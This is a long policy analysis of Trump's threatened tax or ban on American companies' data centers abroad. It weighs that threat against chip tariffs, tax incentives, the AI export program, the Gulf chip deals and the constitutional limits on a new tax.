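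The same law lets companies deduct the cost of American research immediately but requires them to spread deductions for foreign research over 15 years. A penalty on foreign data centers could build on differences like this one. The law also raised the tax credit for new chip factories from 25% to 35% of their cost if construction begins by the end of 2026.

It is hard to say how many data centers the write-offs have added, because companies get the tax break for every qualifying server, including those they would have bought anyway.

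### Chip tariffs

In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows a president to restrict imports that threaten national security. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), cites dependence on foreign factories as the reason. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10% of those it needs.

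The tariff exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs and several other domestic uses. It covers only a few types of chip, within narrow bands of performance and memory speed, as Stan (2026) explains in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. One of them is Nvidia's H200, the chip that Trump agreed to let China buy. An H200 that enters the United States for testing on its way to China is not for an American data center, so the importer pays the 25% tariff. The proclamation rules out the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods.

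The exemption has shielded American data centers from most of the tariff. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, calculates that importers brought $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the country in the first half of 2026 and paid little or no tariff on them. A 25% tariff on all of them would have come to about $36 billion.

The proclamation also provides for a second phase, with broader tariffs and relief for companies that invest in American chip production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in September 2026 that the administration was working on this phase. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If you don't build here, expect to pay". One proposal would tax the servers used in data centers.

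Taiwan has already negotiated a version of this relief. Under a deal from January 2026, a Taiwanese company that builds a chip factory in the United States can import two and a half times the factory's planned output without paying Section 232 tariffs during construction, and one and a half times its output afterward. So if the factory will make 100,000 wafers a year, the company can import 250,000 free of the tariff while it builds and 150,000 once it has finished. (A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once.)

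The second phase could drive data centers abroad if it ended their exemption. A 25% tariff on the $10 billion of servers in the earlier example would cost the company $2.5 billion in Ohio, several times what it gains from the faster write-off, and nothing in Finland. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, makes the same objection. CCIA calculates that such a tariff would raise the cost of an American data center by 15.6% and put about $900 billion of planned construction at risk between 2027 and 2031. The group's members would pay the tariff, so they have an interest in a high figure. The group's estimate has doubled since June, partly because companies have expanded their plans.

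The Commerce Department was supposed to report to Trump by 1 July on the market for data center chips, so he could decide whether to change the tariff. In late October the exemption was still under review. Trump was threatening to tax data centers abroad while his officials considered a tariff that could make domestic ones more expensive.

### Investment pledges

Trump has announced many investment promises in person, often with the company's chief executive beside him. In August 2025 Apple promised to spend $600 billion in the United States over four years. The plans included a server factory in Houston and data centers in North Carolina, Iowa and Oregon, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Donald Trump Announces A Major Investment by Apple in Manufacturing* (2025). Trump said this was $100 billion more than Apple had originally intended, so $500 billion of the total was not new.

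The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in U.S. semiconductor manufacturing. It promised $65 billion of that while Biden was president and the latest $100 billion in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the January deal with Taiwan for the latest increase. TSMC's first Arizona factory is already making chips in volume.

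Foreign governments have also promised money, usually in return for lower tariffs. Japan agreed to $550 billion, South Korea to $350 billion, and Taiwan to $250 billion from its companies plus $250 billion in credit guarantees. Much of the Japanese money is loans and guarantees. The first three Japanese projects, announced in February 2026, came to about $36 billion, most of it for a large gas power plant in Ohio.

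When Apple made its promise, Trump said that commitments from all sources had passed $17 trillion. That is more than half of annual US economic output. In the autumn of 2025, the White House's own website listed less than $9 trillion. A pledge can also include projects that a company would have built anyway. Many of the buildings are real, and they are better evidence than pledges, but their existence doesn't show how many resulted from Trump's deals.

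### The government as a shareholder

In August 2025 the government bought about 10% of Intel, the largest American company that makes its own advanced processors. It paid $8.9 billion, using money that Intel was due to receive under the CHIPS Act of 2022 and a related defense program. The Biden administration had awarded most of that money as grants, and the Trump administration took shares in exchange for it.

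The deal discourages Intel from giving up its factories. If Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51%, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. The Commerce Department has since agreed to invest up to $150 million, also in return for shares, in xLight, a startup that develops lasers for chipmaking machines.

Intel had already built much of the Arizona factory where it began producing its most advanced chips in 2025. It originally expected to open its first Ohio factory that year too, but in February 2025 it delayed the opening to 2030 or 2031. Owning shares in Intel gives the government a reason to want the company to succeed, but it doesn't supply the outside customers Intel needs to fill new factories.

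| Measure | Legal basis | Money involved | Consequence of building abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and federal land | Executive order of July 2025, permitting act of December 2026 | $1.5 trillion of energy investment expected by the administration | None |
| Tax write-offs | Tax law of July 2025 | About $363 billion over ten years | Slower deductions |
| Chip tariff | Proclamation of January 2026 | 25% on a few types of chip | None for chips that never enter the United States |
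| Investment pledges | Deals with companies and governments | $265 billion from TSMC, $550 billion from Japan | Possible loss of tariff relief |
| Stake in Intel | CHIPS Act money | $8.9 billion | More shares for the government if Intel gives up control of its factories |

### A penalty without a border

Trump has previously threatened companies that produce abroad. In May 2025 he told Apple to make its American iPhones in the United States or pay a 25% tariff. At the Apple event that August, he promised a tariff of about 100% on chips, with no charge for companies building in the country.

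Trump explained his thinking in March 2026, while talking about chipmaking. He said an earlier president could have told chip companies that they were free to go to Taiwan but would pay a tariff of 100%, 200% or 300% to "sell it back in here". In that case "nobody would have ever left", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026).

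Tariffs depend on goods crossing the American border. A Google data center in Finland that serves customers in Helsinki exports nothing to the United States. Even if it serves users in Chicago, only data crosses the border, so customs officers have no shipment to tax. Trump would have to charge the company for what it does in another country, which none of his tariffs have done.

Trump's tariff plans also give companies credit for investing at home. He mentioned no such credit in November, so Google would pay for building in Finland however much it built in the United States. If he copied the Taiwan deal and let companies build one and a half times as much abroad as at home without paying, the five hyperscalers as a group would owe nothing, because at most about a quarter of their capacity is abroad. Trump could use such a credit to obtain more pledges, but a tax that no company owed would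 not lead Google to move its Finnish project to the United States.

### Opposition at home

By the time Trump made the threat, many Americans didn't want data centers near them. The complaint he has taken most seriously is about electricity bills. A utility usually recovers the cost of new power plants and lines from all its customers. Suppose it spends $100 million a year to supply a data center that pays only $70 million. If 500,000 households make up the difference, each pays an extra $60 a year. If the data center closes early, they could have to pay much more.

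On 4 March 2026 Trump brought executives from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Oracle and xAI to the White House to sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to provide or pay for all the power their AI projects need and to cover the cost of upgrading the lines that deliver it. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and to pay for the capacity set aside for them even if they didn't use it, which would protect households if a data center closed. Finally, they promised to invest in local jobs and to lend backup power to the grid in an emergency.

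Trump told the executives that their industry needed "some PR help". He expected communities that had rejected data centers to start wanting them.

The opposition grew instead. In August, the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns warned AI companies in Ohio that the backlash could cost Senator Jon Husted his seat. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, where Stargate has its first site, paused new data center projects. Trump called the pause a mistake.

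On 31 August Trump wrote on social media that only communities that wanted to be "backwards and poor" should refuse data centers, and that the others should "let Data Reign". He added, "China could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement." Vice President Vance told reporters that probably 99% of the backlash came from places where data centers had raised electricity bills. ABC7 Chicago's *'Let Data Reign': President Trump stands firmly behind controversial data centers* (2026) also mentions complaints that the pledge on electricity would not settle, about the land and cooling water data centers need and how few workers they employ for their size.

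Voters in 13 states favored limiting data center development in 52 of 53 ballot measures through November 2026, according to a count by the election-tracking website Ballotpedia that Bragg cites. These results don't represent the whole country, because opponents are more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they are already strong. But they are still bad for the industry, since its supporters could campaign too.

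Bragg reports that Democratic challengers who had attacked their opponents over AI policy defeated Republicans in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania in the midterms. Daly and Cooper link anger over data centers and electricity prices to a wave of Democratic victories. Many other issues affected those races, so we can't say how many seats Democrats won because of data centers.

### "Make them pay you"

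Trump answered on 20 November that communities should bargain with the companies and take their money instead of turning them away. "Make them pay you," he said.

Daly and Cooper report that companies are promising to accept fewer public subsidies, keep fewer secrets and give more money to communities that let them build. But neither they nor Bragg repeats the two payments Trump described, $50,000 to teachers in Louisiana and $10,000 each to residents elsewhere. Trump named no company or town for either, and his account is the only evidence that the payments took place as he described.

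A large developer could afford both sums. Giving $10,000 to every resident of a town of 5,000 would cost $50 million, or 0.5% of the price of a $10 billion data center. Paying 300 teachers $50,000 each would cost $15 million. The teachers' money in the Louisiana story may instead have come from local sales taxes. School districts there depend heavily on these taxes, and some use them to supplement teachers' pay, so a construction boom can raise that pay even if the developer made no deal to win approval.

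A tax on foreign data centers would help American towns bargain with AI companies. Suppose a company expects to make $10 billion from a site in Ohio and $9.5 billion from one in Finland. If the Ohio town asks for more than $500 million, the company will do better in Finland. A $2 billion tax on the Finnish site would raise that limit to $2.5 billion. The town could rarely get that much, because the company could also go to another American town, but its threat to leave the country would lose most of its force.

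It would not help with towns that refuse a data center at any price. If enough towns refuse, a company that can't build in the United States and must pay to build abroad may build less.

### How old the China argument is

Trump may have brought up China in November to defend unpopular construction by making opposition to it sound like help for a rival, or he may have been acting on an aim he has held for years.

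The timing suggests that Trump did not invent the China argument in response to the backlash. He used it at the Stargate launch, 19 months before the "Let Data Reign" post and before data centers became a major issue in national elections. The threat also came 17 days after the midterms, too late to help any Republican who was on the ballot.

But the administration has changed its argument to suit the occasion. In January 2025 it described China as a competitor that would otherwise have received the investment. In March 2026, when bills were the main concern, Trump said the United States was already far ahead of China. In August the administration said China was pleased that American towns were turning data centers away. Trump first said in November that China would take data centers that American companies built in other countries.

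Trump's complaint about Google in September also points to a domestic motive. It was his first known objection to a particular foreign data center, and he talked about American permits and the economic value of AI. Two months later he applied the China argument to Finland as well, although nothing about the project had made it more useful to China.

Republicans have also used China to argue for the permitting act. House Speaker Mike Johnson linked it to national security and competition with China, MPR News reports, and Trump did much the same when he signed it, according to One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026). The opening summary of the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) begins with faster permits, lower costs and jobs. Shorter reviews for power lines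 could serve all of these purposes, so politicians can emphasize whichever suits their audience.

The best explanation is probably that Trump has long wanted AI investment in the United States and sincerely sees China as the main competitor for it. His wish to punish American companies for building elsewhere is much newer, and it appeared as they were struggling to find sites at home. If fear of China were the main reason for the threat, his government would probably have discouraged large AI sites in other countries from the start. Instead, it supported OpenAI's Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, and in the month of the threat it agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars of advanced American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

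## The competing policy of selling American AI abroad

The Qatar agreement was part of an effort that began in 2025 to get as much of the world as possible to use American AI. Officials justify this policy with the same race against China that Trump cited in November 2026. But they expect to win it by supplying other countries with American chips, cloud services and models, which often means putting data centers in those countries.

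### The case for exporting

The export chapter of the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan proposes selling the "full AI technology stack" to every country willing to join an American alliance. The stack is everything a customer needs to use AI, from chips and data centers to cloud services, models and finished applications. The plan calls a failure to meet foreign demand "an unforced error", because those countries would turn to America's rivals.

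The policy's reasoning is that most countries want AI but can't make advanced chips or train frontier models, so they have to buy from the United States or China. Once a country has adopted one supplier's chips and software, switching is expensive, so early sales lead to later ones, and the supplier can spend the revenue on its next generation of products. The supplier's government also gains influence, because it can threaten to withhold new chips and updates. If the United States turns a customer away, China gets the sales and the influence instead.

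Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied the idea even to China. In July 2025 he defended selling it one of Nvidia's weaker chips by saying the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

By this reasoning, an American data center in Helsinki is a gain, because Finnish companies will store their data in it and train their staff on its software. Trump counted a data center like that as a loss, because he thinks China will take the data centers that American companies build abroad. Supporters of exports also expect China to take what the United States gives up, but they think it will take the customers if American companies stay at home.

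The export argument depends on how hard it is to leave a supplier, which varies between layers of the stack. Programmers have written software for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA tools since 2007, and they have to rewrite and retest some of it to use another make of chip. Large developers can manage this, and Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. Leaving a cloud company means moving large amounts of data, which the companies have often charged for, though a European Union law bans such charges from January 2027. Models are the easiest layer to replace, because a business can often switch by changing a few lines of code and checking that the new model does the job.

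Countries that are denied American chips also probably couldn't buy many Chinese ones soon. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, took this as proof that the Chinese stack had arrived, but the deputy minister's office withdrew the statement within a day or so. Huawei doesn't make enough chips to fill even its own largest data center. In the 2010s, by contrast, it had plenty of cheap equipment for countries building mobile phone networks. The argument for exports will become stronger if Huawei's output grows. It is already stronger for models, because anyone can download the best Chinese ones.

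Suppose a bank in Helsinki uses an American model on an American company's servers in Finland, and Trump's tax causes the company to close them. The bank has several alternatives:

| The bank's new arrangement | Chips designed in | Cloud company | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same service from servers in Virginia | US | American | American |
| A European cloud company with an American model | US | European | American |
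| A European cloud company with a free Chinese model | US | European | Chinese |
| A Chinese cloud company's site in Europe | US or China | Chinese | Chinese |

Data laws may prevent the bank from using a data center in Virginia. It would then most likely choose a European cloud company, and the United States would keep the chip sale but lose the cloud business. The bank would still have to choose a model. It would be unlikely to move entirely to Chinese technology, but the tax would give Chinese developers a chance they didn't have before.

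### The American AI Exports Program

In Executive Order 14320, issued on 23 July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an AI export program. Under the order, consortia of companies propose complete packages of American AI for foreign buyers and explain who will build, own and operate the data centers. Trump therefore treated data centers abroad as a normal part of selling American AI 16 months before he threatened to tax them.

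The department started slowly. In March 2026 William Kimmitt, its under secretary for international trade, announced that it would invite proposals, saying that the United States could lead in AI only if it was able to sell the technology to its allies (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026)). The three-month application period began on 1 April, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026).

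Consortia submitted 78 proposals to the U.S. AI export program, three times as many as officials had expected. Each included hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, said in July, "This is a race America has to win." *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) also reports officials' concern that the Commerce and State Departments had too few staff for the work.

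On Monday 16 November, four days before Trump's threat, the department chose the first 33 consortia for the scheme, which it had by then renamed the American SI Exports Program. American diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign governments and companies from what officials call a "menu". When a buyer chooses a package, the consortium gets faster export control reviews, help from American officials in dealing with the foreign government, and priority referrals for federal financing, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. As an example of such financing, the law firm Pillsbury cites ExportAI, an initiative that the government's Export-Import Bank launched in May 2026 to support AI exports.

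Companies without a full package could apply from 30 November for help with a single deal. They need to cover only the layers the buyer wants, according to the American AI Exports Program's website. The department is also setting up a center as the "primary national gateway" for these exports (International Trade Administration, *National SI Center*, 2026).

Not every package requires a new building abroad. Salesforce, which sells business software, leads one of the 33 consortia. Its package is largely AI agents that run on its existing cloud service, and the company already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A customer could use much of that remotely, unless it is a government that wants its own large AI data center or wants to keep its data inside its borders.

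The two policies would conflict for such a customer. If an American consortium planned a data center in Kenya, the Commerce Department could speed up its chip license and refer it to a federal lender, and then another part of the government would tax the consortium for building there.

An official designation also doesn't guarantee a sale. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. They think a package for a rich country that already buys from Microsoft does little to compete with China. The program achieves more where a Chinese bid would otherwise have won, but such deals are harder to find, and the department's count of 33 consortia doesn't show how many there are.

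In the month of the threat, the administration was planning more help for AI companies expanding abroad. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'* relays a report that the administration would give about a dozen AI companies this status to help them expand overseas and compete better with Chinese rivals. The article mentions Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic among the likely choices.

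### Data centers in the Gulf

Trump's largest deals for AI data centers abroad are in the Persian Gulf, where governments have money, energy and land but have needed American permission to buy the best chips.

In May 2025 Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus there with the government of the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati technology company G42 is building it. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate with Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centers there.

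Saudi Arabia created its own AI company, Humain, the same month. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, whose American partners include Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and xAI. The company has aimed for about 1.9 gigawatts of data centers by 2030. In November 2025, it announced plans with xAI for a 500-megawatt site.

In November 2025, a year and a day before he threatened to tax American data centers abroad, Trump spoke to Saudi and American executives. He said that the two countries had just signed an AI agreement and that he had ended Biden's "ridiculous" restrictions. He also said the United States would work with "friends and partners, like those in this room" to build the world's most powerful AI ecosystem (Trump, 2025, *Remarks at the United States-Saudi Investment Forum*). He didn't say how much of that ecosystem would be in Saudi Arabia, and he was also asking the Saudis to invest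 more than $1 trillion in the United States.

In the same speech Trump complained about the loss of chipmaking to Taiwan, which he would cite in November 2026 as a warning about data centers. But he did not give that warning in 2025, when his audience was buying American AI for use in Saudi Arabia.

The Commerce Department approved chips for both countries on the day of the speech. G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Microsoft had separate licenses for its own data centers in the Emirates.

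Qatar followed on 23 November 2026, three days after the threat. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. QAI, Qatar's national AI company, can have 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. The agreement includes rules on physical security, remote access and checking customers' identities, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will monitor compliance.

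| | Local company | Announced plans | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, including 1 for Stargate UAE | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025, plus Microsoft's licenses |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | About 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for Humain in November 2025 |
| Qatar | QAI | No power figure in the Commerce announcement | Up to 100,000 for QAI and 200,000 for American operators through 2028 |

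These figures are mostly plans and legal limits, and far fewer chips are running. None of the 5-gigawatt campus was running at the end of 2025, and its first 200 megawatts were due during 2026. At 2 kilowatts per chip, as in Abilene, G42's 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 7% of the power planned for Stargate UAE. Microsoft was already running chips in the country, and said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there. That is roughly 6,800 H100-equivalents, since the A100 is less than a third as fast as the H100.

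The Qatari approval is much larger. If the 200,000 chips for American operators perform like those in Abilene, they will have the computing power of about 500,000 H100s and need around 400 megawatts, four-fifths as much as the 500-megawatt Finnish site in the earlier example. Trump's government gave the approval on the Monday after he said American companies would not be building data centers in other countries.

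The chips would be safer from China in Finland than in Qatar, which is within range of Iranian missiles and isn't in NATO. But Qatar made a deal with Trump, and the Commerce Department's announcement links the chips to that May 2025 economic partnership, which is worth at least $1.2 trillion and includes Qatari investment in the United States. Google's investment in Finland gave Trump nothing he could announce.

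### The Quad accelerator

Trump also promoted AI abroad during the trip that ended in Shenzhen. On 17 November he met the leaders of Australia, India and Japan in Manila, at the Quad's first summit in two years. They endorsed the Quad SI Accelerator, a joint effort to widen Indo-Pacific countries' access to AI from trusted suppliers (EconoTimes, *Quad Leaders Back AI Accelerator* (2026)). Trump said he wanted the technology to be "dominated by nations that share our values" (*Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry* (2026)).

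The governments attached more than $85 million to the plan. The money was not new, because the four countries' foreign ministers had presented the same figure on 31 October, according to Jha (2026), in *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans*. The sum is less than 1% of the cost of a $10 billion data center, so the accelerator can pay for training, advice and some computing time but not much construction.

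By Friday Trump was describing a different project. He said the four countries were aligning "to develop superintelligence", then said the United States would take part only "on a limited basis", to keep the technology at home. Prokerala's *Trump puts limits on Quad AI plan* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS, notes that he didn't explain how the partners would divide the work or what research the United States would share.

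The remark makes some sense if Trump was distinguishing between developing AI and using it. The United States could keep its best research at home and still help Indonesia or Vietnam use the resulting models, which is all the leaders had endorsed in Manila. But a country can't rely on American AI for its hospitals and banks if it doubts that the service will continue, and Trump's wording gave the partners a reason to doubt it. Three days earlier, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had said that the Quad aimed to provide "trusted solutions" for the region.

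### Ways to reconcile the two policies

The administration could tax American companies that build data centers abroad while still allowing chip sales to foreign owners. The United States would earn export revenue, and American companies would spend their construction money at home. The August 2025 trade agreement with the European Union fits this approach, because the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its own computing centers.

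The Gulf agreements don't fit the China rationale for the threat. Two-thirds of Qatar's chips are for American operators, and the preliminary Emirati deal set aside four-fifths for them. The remote access rule gives American companies an advantage in the five countries where BIS most fears smuggling. In each case officials preferred American operators, presumably because the government can punish them more easily if chips go missing. A tax on those companies would leave more of the chips with foreign owners, which is riskier if the danger is China.

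The government could instead keep training at home and allow inference abroad. This comes closest to what Trump seems to want. According to Rainey's *Trump Defends Data Centers* (2026), Trump believes the most advanced forms of AI must stay in American hands. Foreign customers mostly need inference, which also gains the most from a nearby data center.

But the same chips can train models and answer questions, and an operator can switch between the two overnight. An inspector can't tell from the outside which one a building is doing. Developers also now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of practice problems, which is inference work that they can spread over many sites.

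A limit on the size of each site would be easier to enforce. BIS already adds up the capacity of linked data centers for the remote access rule. But a 100-megawatt site, though too small for frontier training, would hold about 50,000 chips at the Abilene ratio, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 slower chips. A size limit could therefore keep the largest training runs in the United States, but companies could still train good models abroad. Stargate UAE would far exceed any such limit.

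Another possibility is to require companies to keep a minimum share of their computing capacity at home. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, did this for American cloud companies that wanted general permission to ship chips abroad. They had to keep at least half their AI computing capacity in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies, which included Finland. The five hyperscalers have at most about a quarter of their capacity abroad, so together they would have met the 50% requirement.

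Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would drop the rule, which no one had ever enforced. It was the only regulation that set how much of their capacity American cloud companies had to keep in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it as part of the remote access rule, effective 19 November 2026, the day before Trump demanded that data centers stay in the country.

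Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, urged the administration in February 2025 to change Biden's Diffusion Rule. He warned that its limits would push other countries toward Chinese AI, much as they had turned to Chinese equipment for 5G networks. Microsoft had a financial interest in the change, but the administration accepted the same reasoning. A heavy tax on data centers abroad would be open to the same objection, and would hit close allies that the rule had largely spared.

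The Emirati agreement contains a milder version of a requirement to build at home. The Emirates promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in their own country. Trump could ask American companies for a similar promise, which they could easily keep because they already build mostly in the United States.

He could also exempt friendly countries. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind SI supply chains. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. An exemption for these countries would protect the projects in Qatar and the Emirates, but not those in Saudi Arabia. American companies would still pay to build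 in Finland and Germany, which are NATO allies, but not in Singapore, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling.

Trump made none of these distinctions on 20 November. The Commerce Department had an obvious chance to make them three days later, when it approved 200,000 chips for American operators in Qatar, but its announcement doesn't mention a tax. Just before the threat, when the department's Bureau of Industry and Security released the remote access rule, it described the United States as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes.

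The two policies may come from different people. Commerce officials have spent more than a year working on exports, and Trump said he hadn't told his staff about the tax. He may also have made the threat as a bargaining tactic, intending to lift it for companies and countries that offer him something. That would match how he has used tariffs and explain why Qatar got its chips. But this is a guess about his motives, and a company deciding whether to build in Germany can't rely on it.

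### What allies and companies stand to lose

Amazon has one of the largest projects at risk. In October 2026 its cloud division, AWS, announced plans to invest €18 billion in Germany in 2027, some of it in data centers. Deutscher (2026), in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*, suggests that a large tax might lead companies to revise plans like this one and Google's in Finland. She also points out that an AI data center would be hard to define. AWS sites abroad contain many AI chips but also do ordinary computing, and some are older than today's language models.

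Microsoft would have trouble keeping a promise to its European customers, because a tax on new sites would make its expansion there more expensive. In April 2025 it promised to expand its data center capacity in Europe by 40% in two years, and to go to court if any government ordered it to stop operating there. It made these promises to calm fears that an American president might one day cut Europe off, but the promise to sue doesn't obviously cover a tax.

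Exporters were already dealing with the remote access rule when Trump spoke. Deutscher cites a Financial Times report that at least two chipmakers had suspended some shipments because of the rule. It specifies which sales need a license, but companies have no such guidance on the tax, so the safest course is to delay projects they haven't started.

For years, Europeans have been calling for computing that doesn't depend on American companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market, and European companies have about 15%. The calls grew louder in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software. In November 2025,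 France and Germany held a summit in Berlin on reducing Europe's digital dependence.

Trump's threat gives supporters of European technological independence a new argument. Previously, they worried mainly that Washington would read Europeans' data or order American companies to cut off a customer. Trump has now said he might stop those companies from building in Europe. A European government that expects to need much more computing capacity in five years has to consider whether American companies will be allowed to supply it, even if the government trusts those companies completely.

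Acting on the argument would be slow and expensive. In February 2025 the EU announced its main plan for catching up in AI computing, which is to put €20 billion toward up to five "gigafactories", AI data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If all five opened with chips like those in Abilene, they would have the computing power of about 1.25 million H100s, roughly a tenth of what the five American hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025. Europe would also have to buy most of the chips from Nvidia or another American designer, which would need continued permission from the US government to sell them.

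## What a ban or a tax would require in law

On 20 November Trump alternated between threatening to ban American companies from building data centers abroad and threatening to tax them for it. Only Congress can create a tax, but it has already given presidents several powers to impose bans.

Inquisitr noted that Trump named no legal authority for a ban or a tax. Lawyers have written extensively about his tariffs and his charges on chip sales to China, but none seems to have published an analysis of the data center threat. Anyone judging its prospects has to reason from those related measures.

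### A tax from Congress

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and requires revenue bills to start in the House. Congress can also tax what Americans earn in other countries. In *Cook v. Tait* (1924), the Supreme Court upheld an income tax on an American whose home and property were in Mexico.

Congress would still have to design the tax to fit constitutional limits. A tax on merely owning a data center might count as a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, so a tax based on the value of servers shipped from the United States to Finland could be challenged. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and insurance for exports,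 but allowed a general tax on the income of a company that mostly exported. A tax on a foreign site's profits would probably be constitutional.

The votes for a ban or a tax are harder to find. Republicans had about six weeks left in control of Congress when Trump spoke. From January, Democrats will have at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). In *2026 Midterm Elections Shift Control of Congress, Reshaping Tax Policy Outlook*, Colgren (2026) expects sweeping tax bills to become less likely and sees more room for narrow bipartisan ones. A tax on foreign data centers could be one of those, but leading Democrats have been working on taxes for domestic data centers.

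In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to stop companies from deducting the full cost of AI data center equipment in the first year, unless the building meets a high environmental standard. Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, went further in August. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would end the same deduction for new data centers and tax the receipts of those in the United States at a "low single-digit rate". It says only that foreign sites serving the American market need "further consideration".

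The white paper is more definite about data centers in space. If a company tried to avoid the tax by treating an orbiting data center as foreign, its American customers would have to withhold tax from their payments. Congress could copy this rule for data centers in Finland, but it would apply only to services sold to Americans, so a site serving only Helsinki would owe nothing.

*New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a Tax Foundation analysis by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, warns that both Democratic plans could push construction abroad. The Tax Foundation is a think tank that generally opposes such taxes. Trump and the Democrats could conceivably make a deal in which each accepts the other's tax. But if Congress taxed domestic and foreign sites equally, companies would pay more without having any new reason to build in the United States.

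### A $10 billion site under the tax code

The tax code already favors building data centers in the United States. Under Section 168, a company cannot immediately deduct the cost of a server that spends more than half the year abroad, and must spread the deduction over six tax years instead.

Suppose a company is choosing between Ohio and Finland for a $10 billion site, with $7 billion going to servers and networking and $3 billion to the building, power and cooling. It would own either site directly. At a tax rate of 21% and an interest rate of 8%, the deductions for the $7 billion are worth:

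Ohio: 21% × $7 billion = $1.47 billion  
Finland: about $1.22 billion in today's money

Ohio is therefore ahead by about $250 million. The building makes almost no difference, since the company would write it off over 39 years in Ohio and 40 in Finland. Some of the power and cooling equipment would also qualify for the immediate deduction in Ohio, so the true advantage is a little larger.

That is much less than a long delay would cost. At the common industry estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the $10 billion site would draw about 200 megawatts. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a year's delay costs $550 million per 100 megawatts, or $1.1 billion for this site. If the site took a year longer in Ohio than in Finland, the company would choose Finland under current law. An added tax would have to exceed $850 million, or 8.5% of the site's cost, to reverse that decision.

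| Rule for the site | Ohio's tax advantage over Finland | Enough to offset a year's delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | $250 million | No |
| Congress ends the immediate deduction for new data centers at home | $70 million | No |
| Congress adds a 10% tax on the cost of foreign sites | $1.25 billion | Yes, narrowly |
| Congress allows no deduction for servers abroad | $1.47 billion | Yes |

Congress could therefore penalize foreign data centers heavily by denying the deductions, without creating a new tax. The Treasury couldn't deny them on Trump's orders, because they are in the statute.

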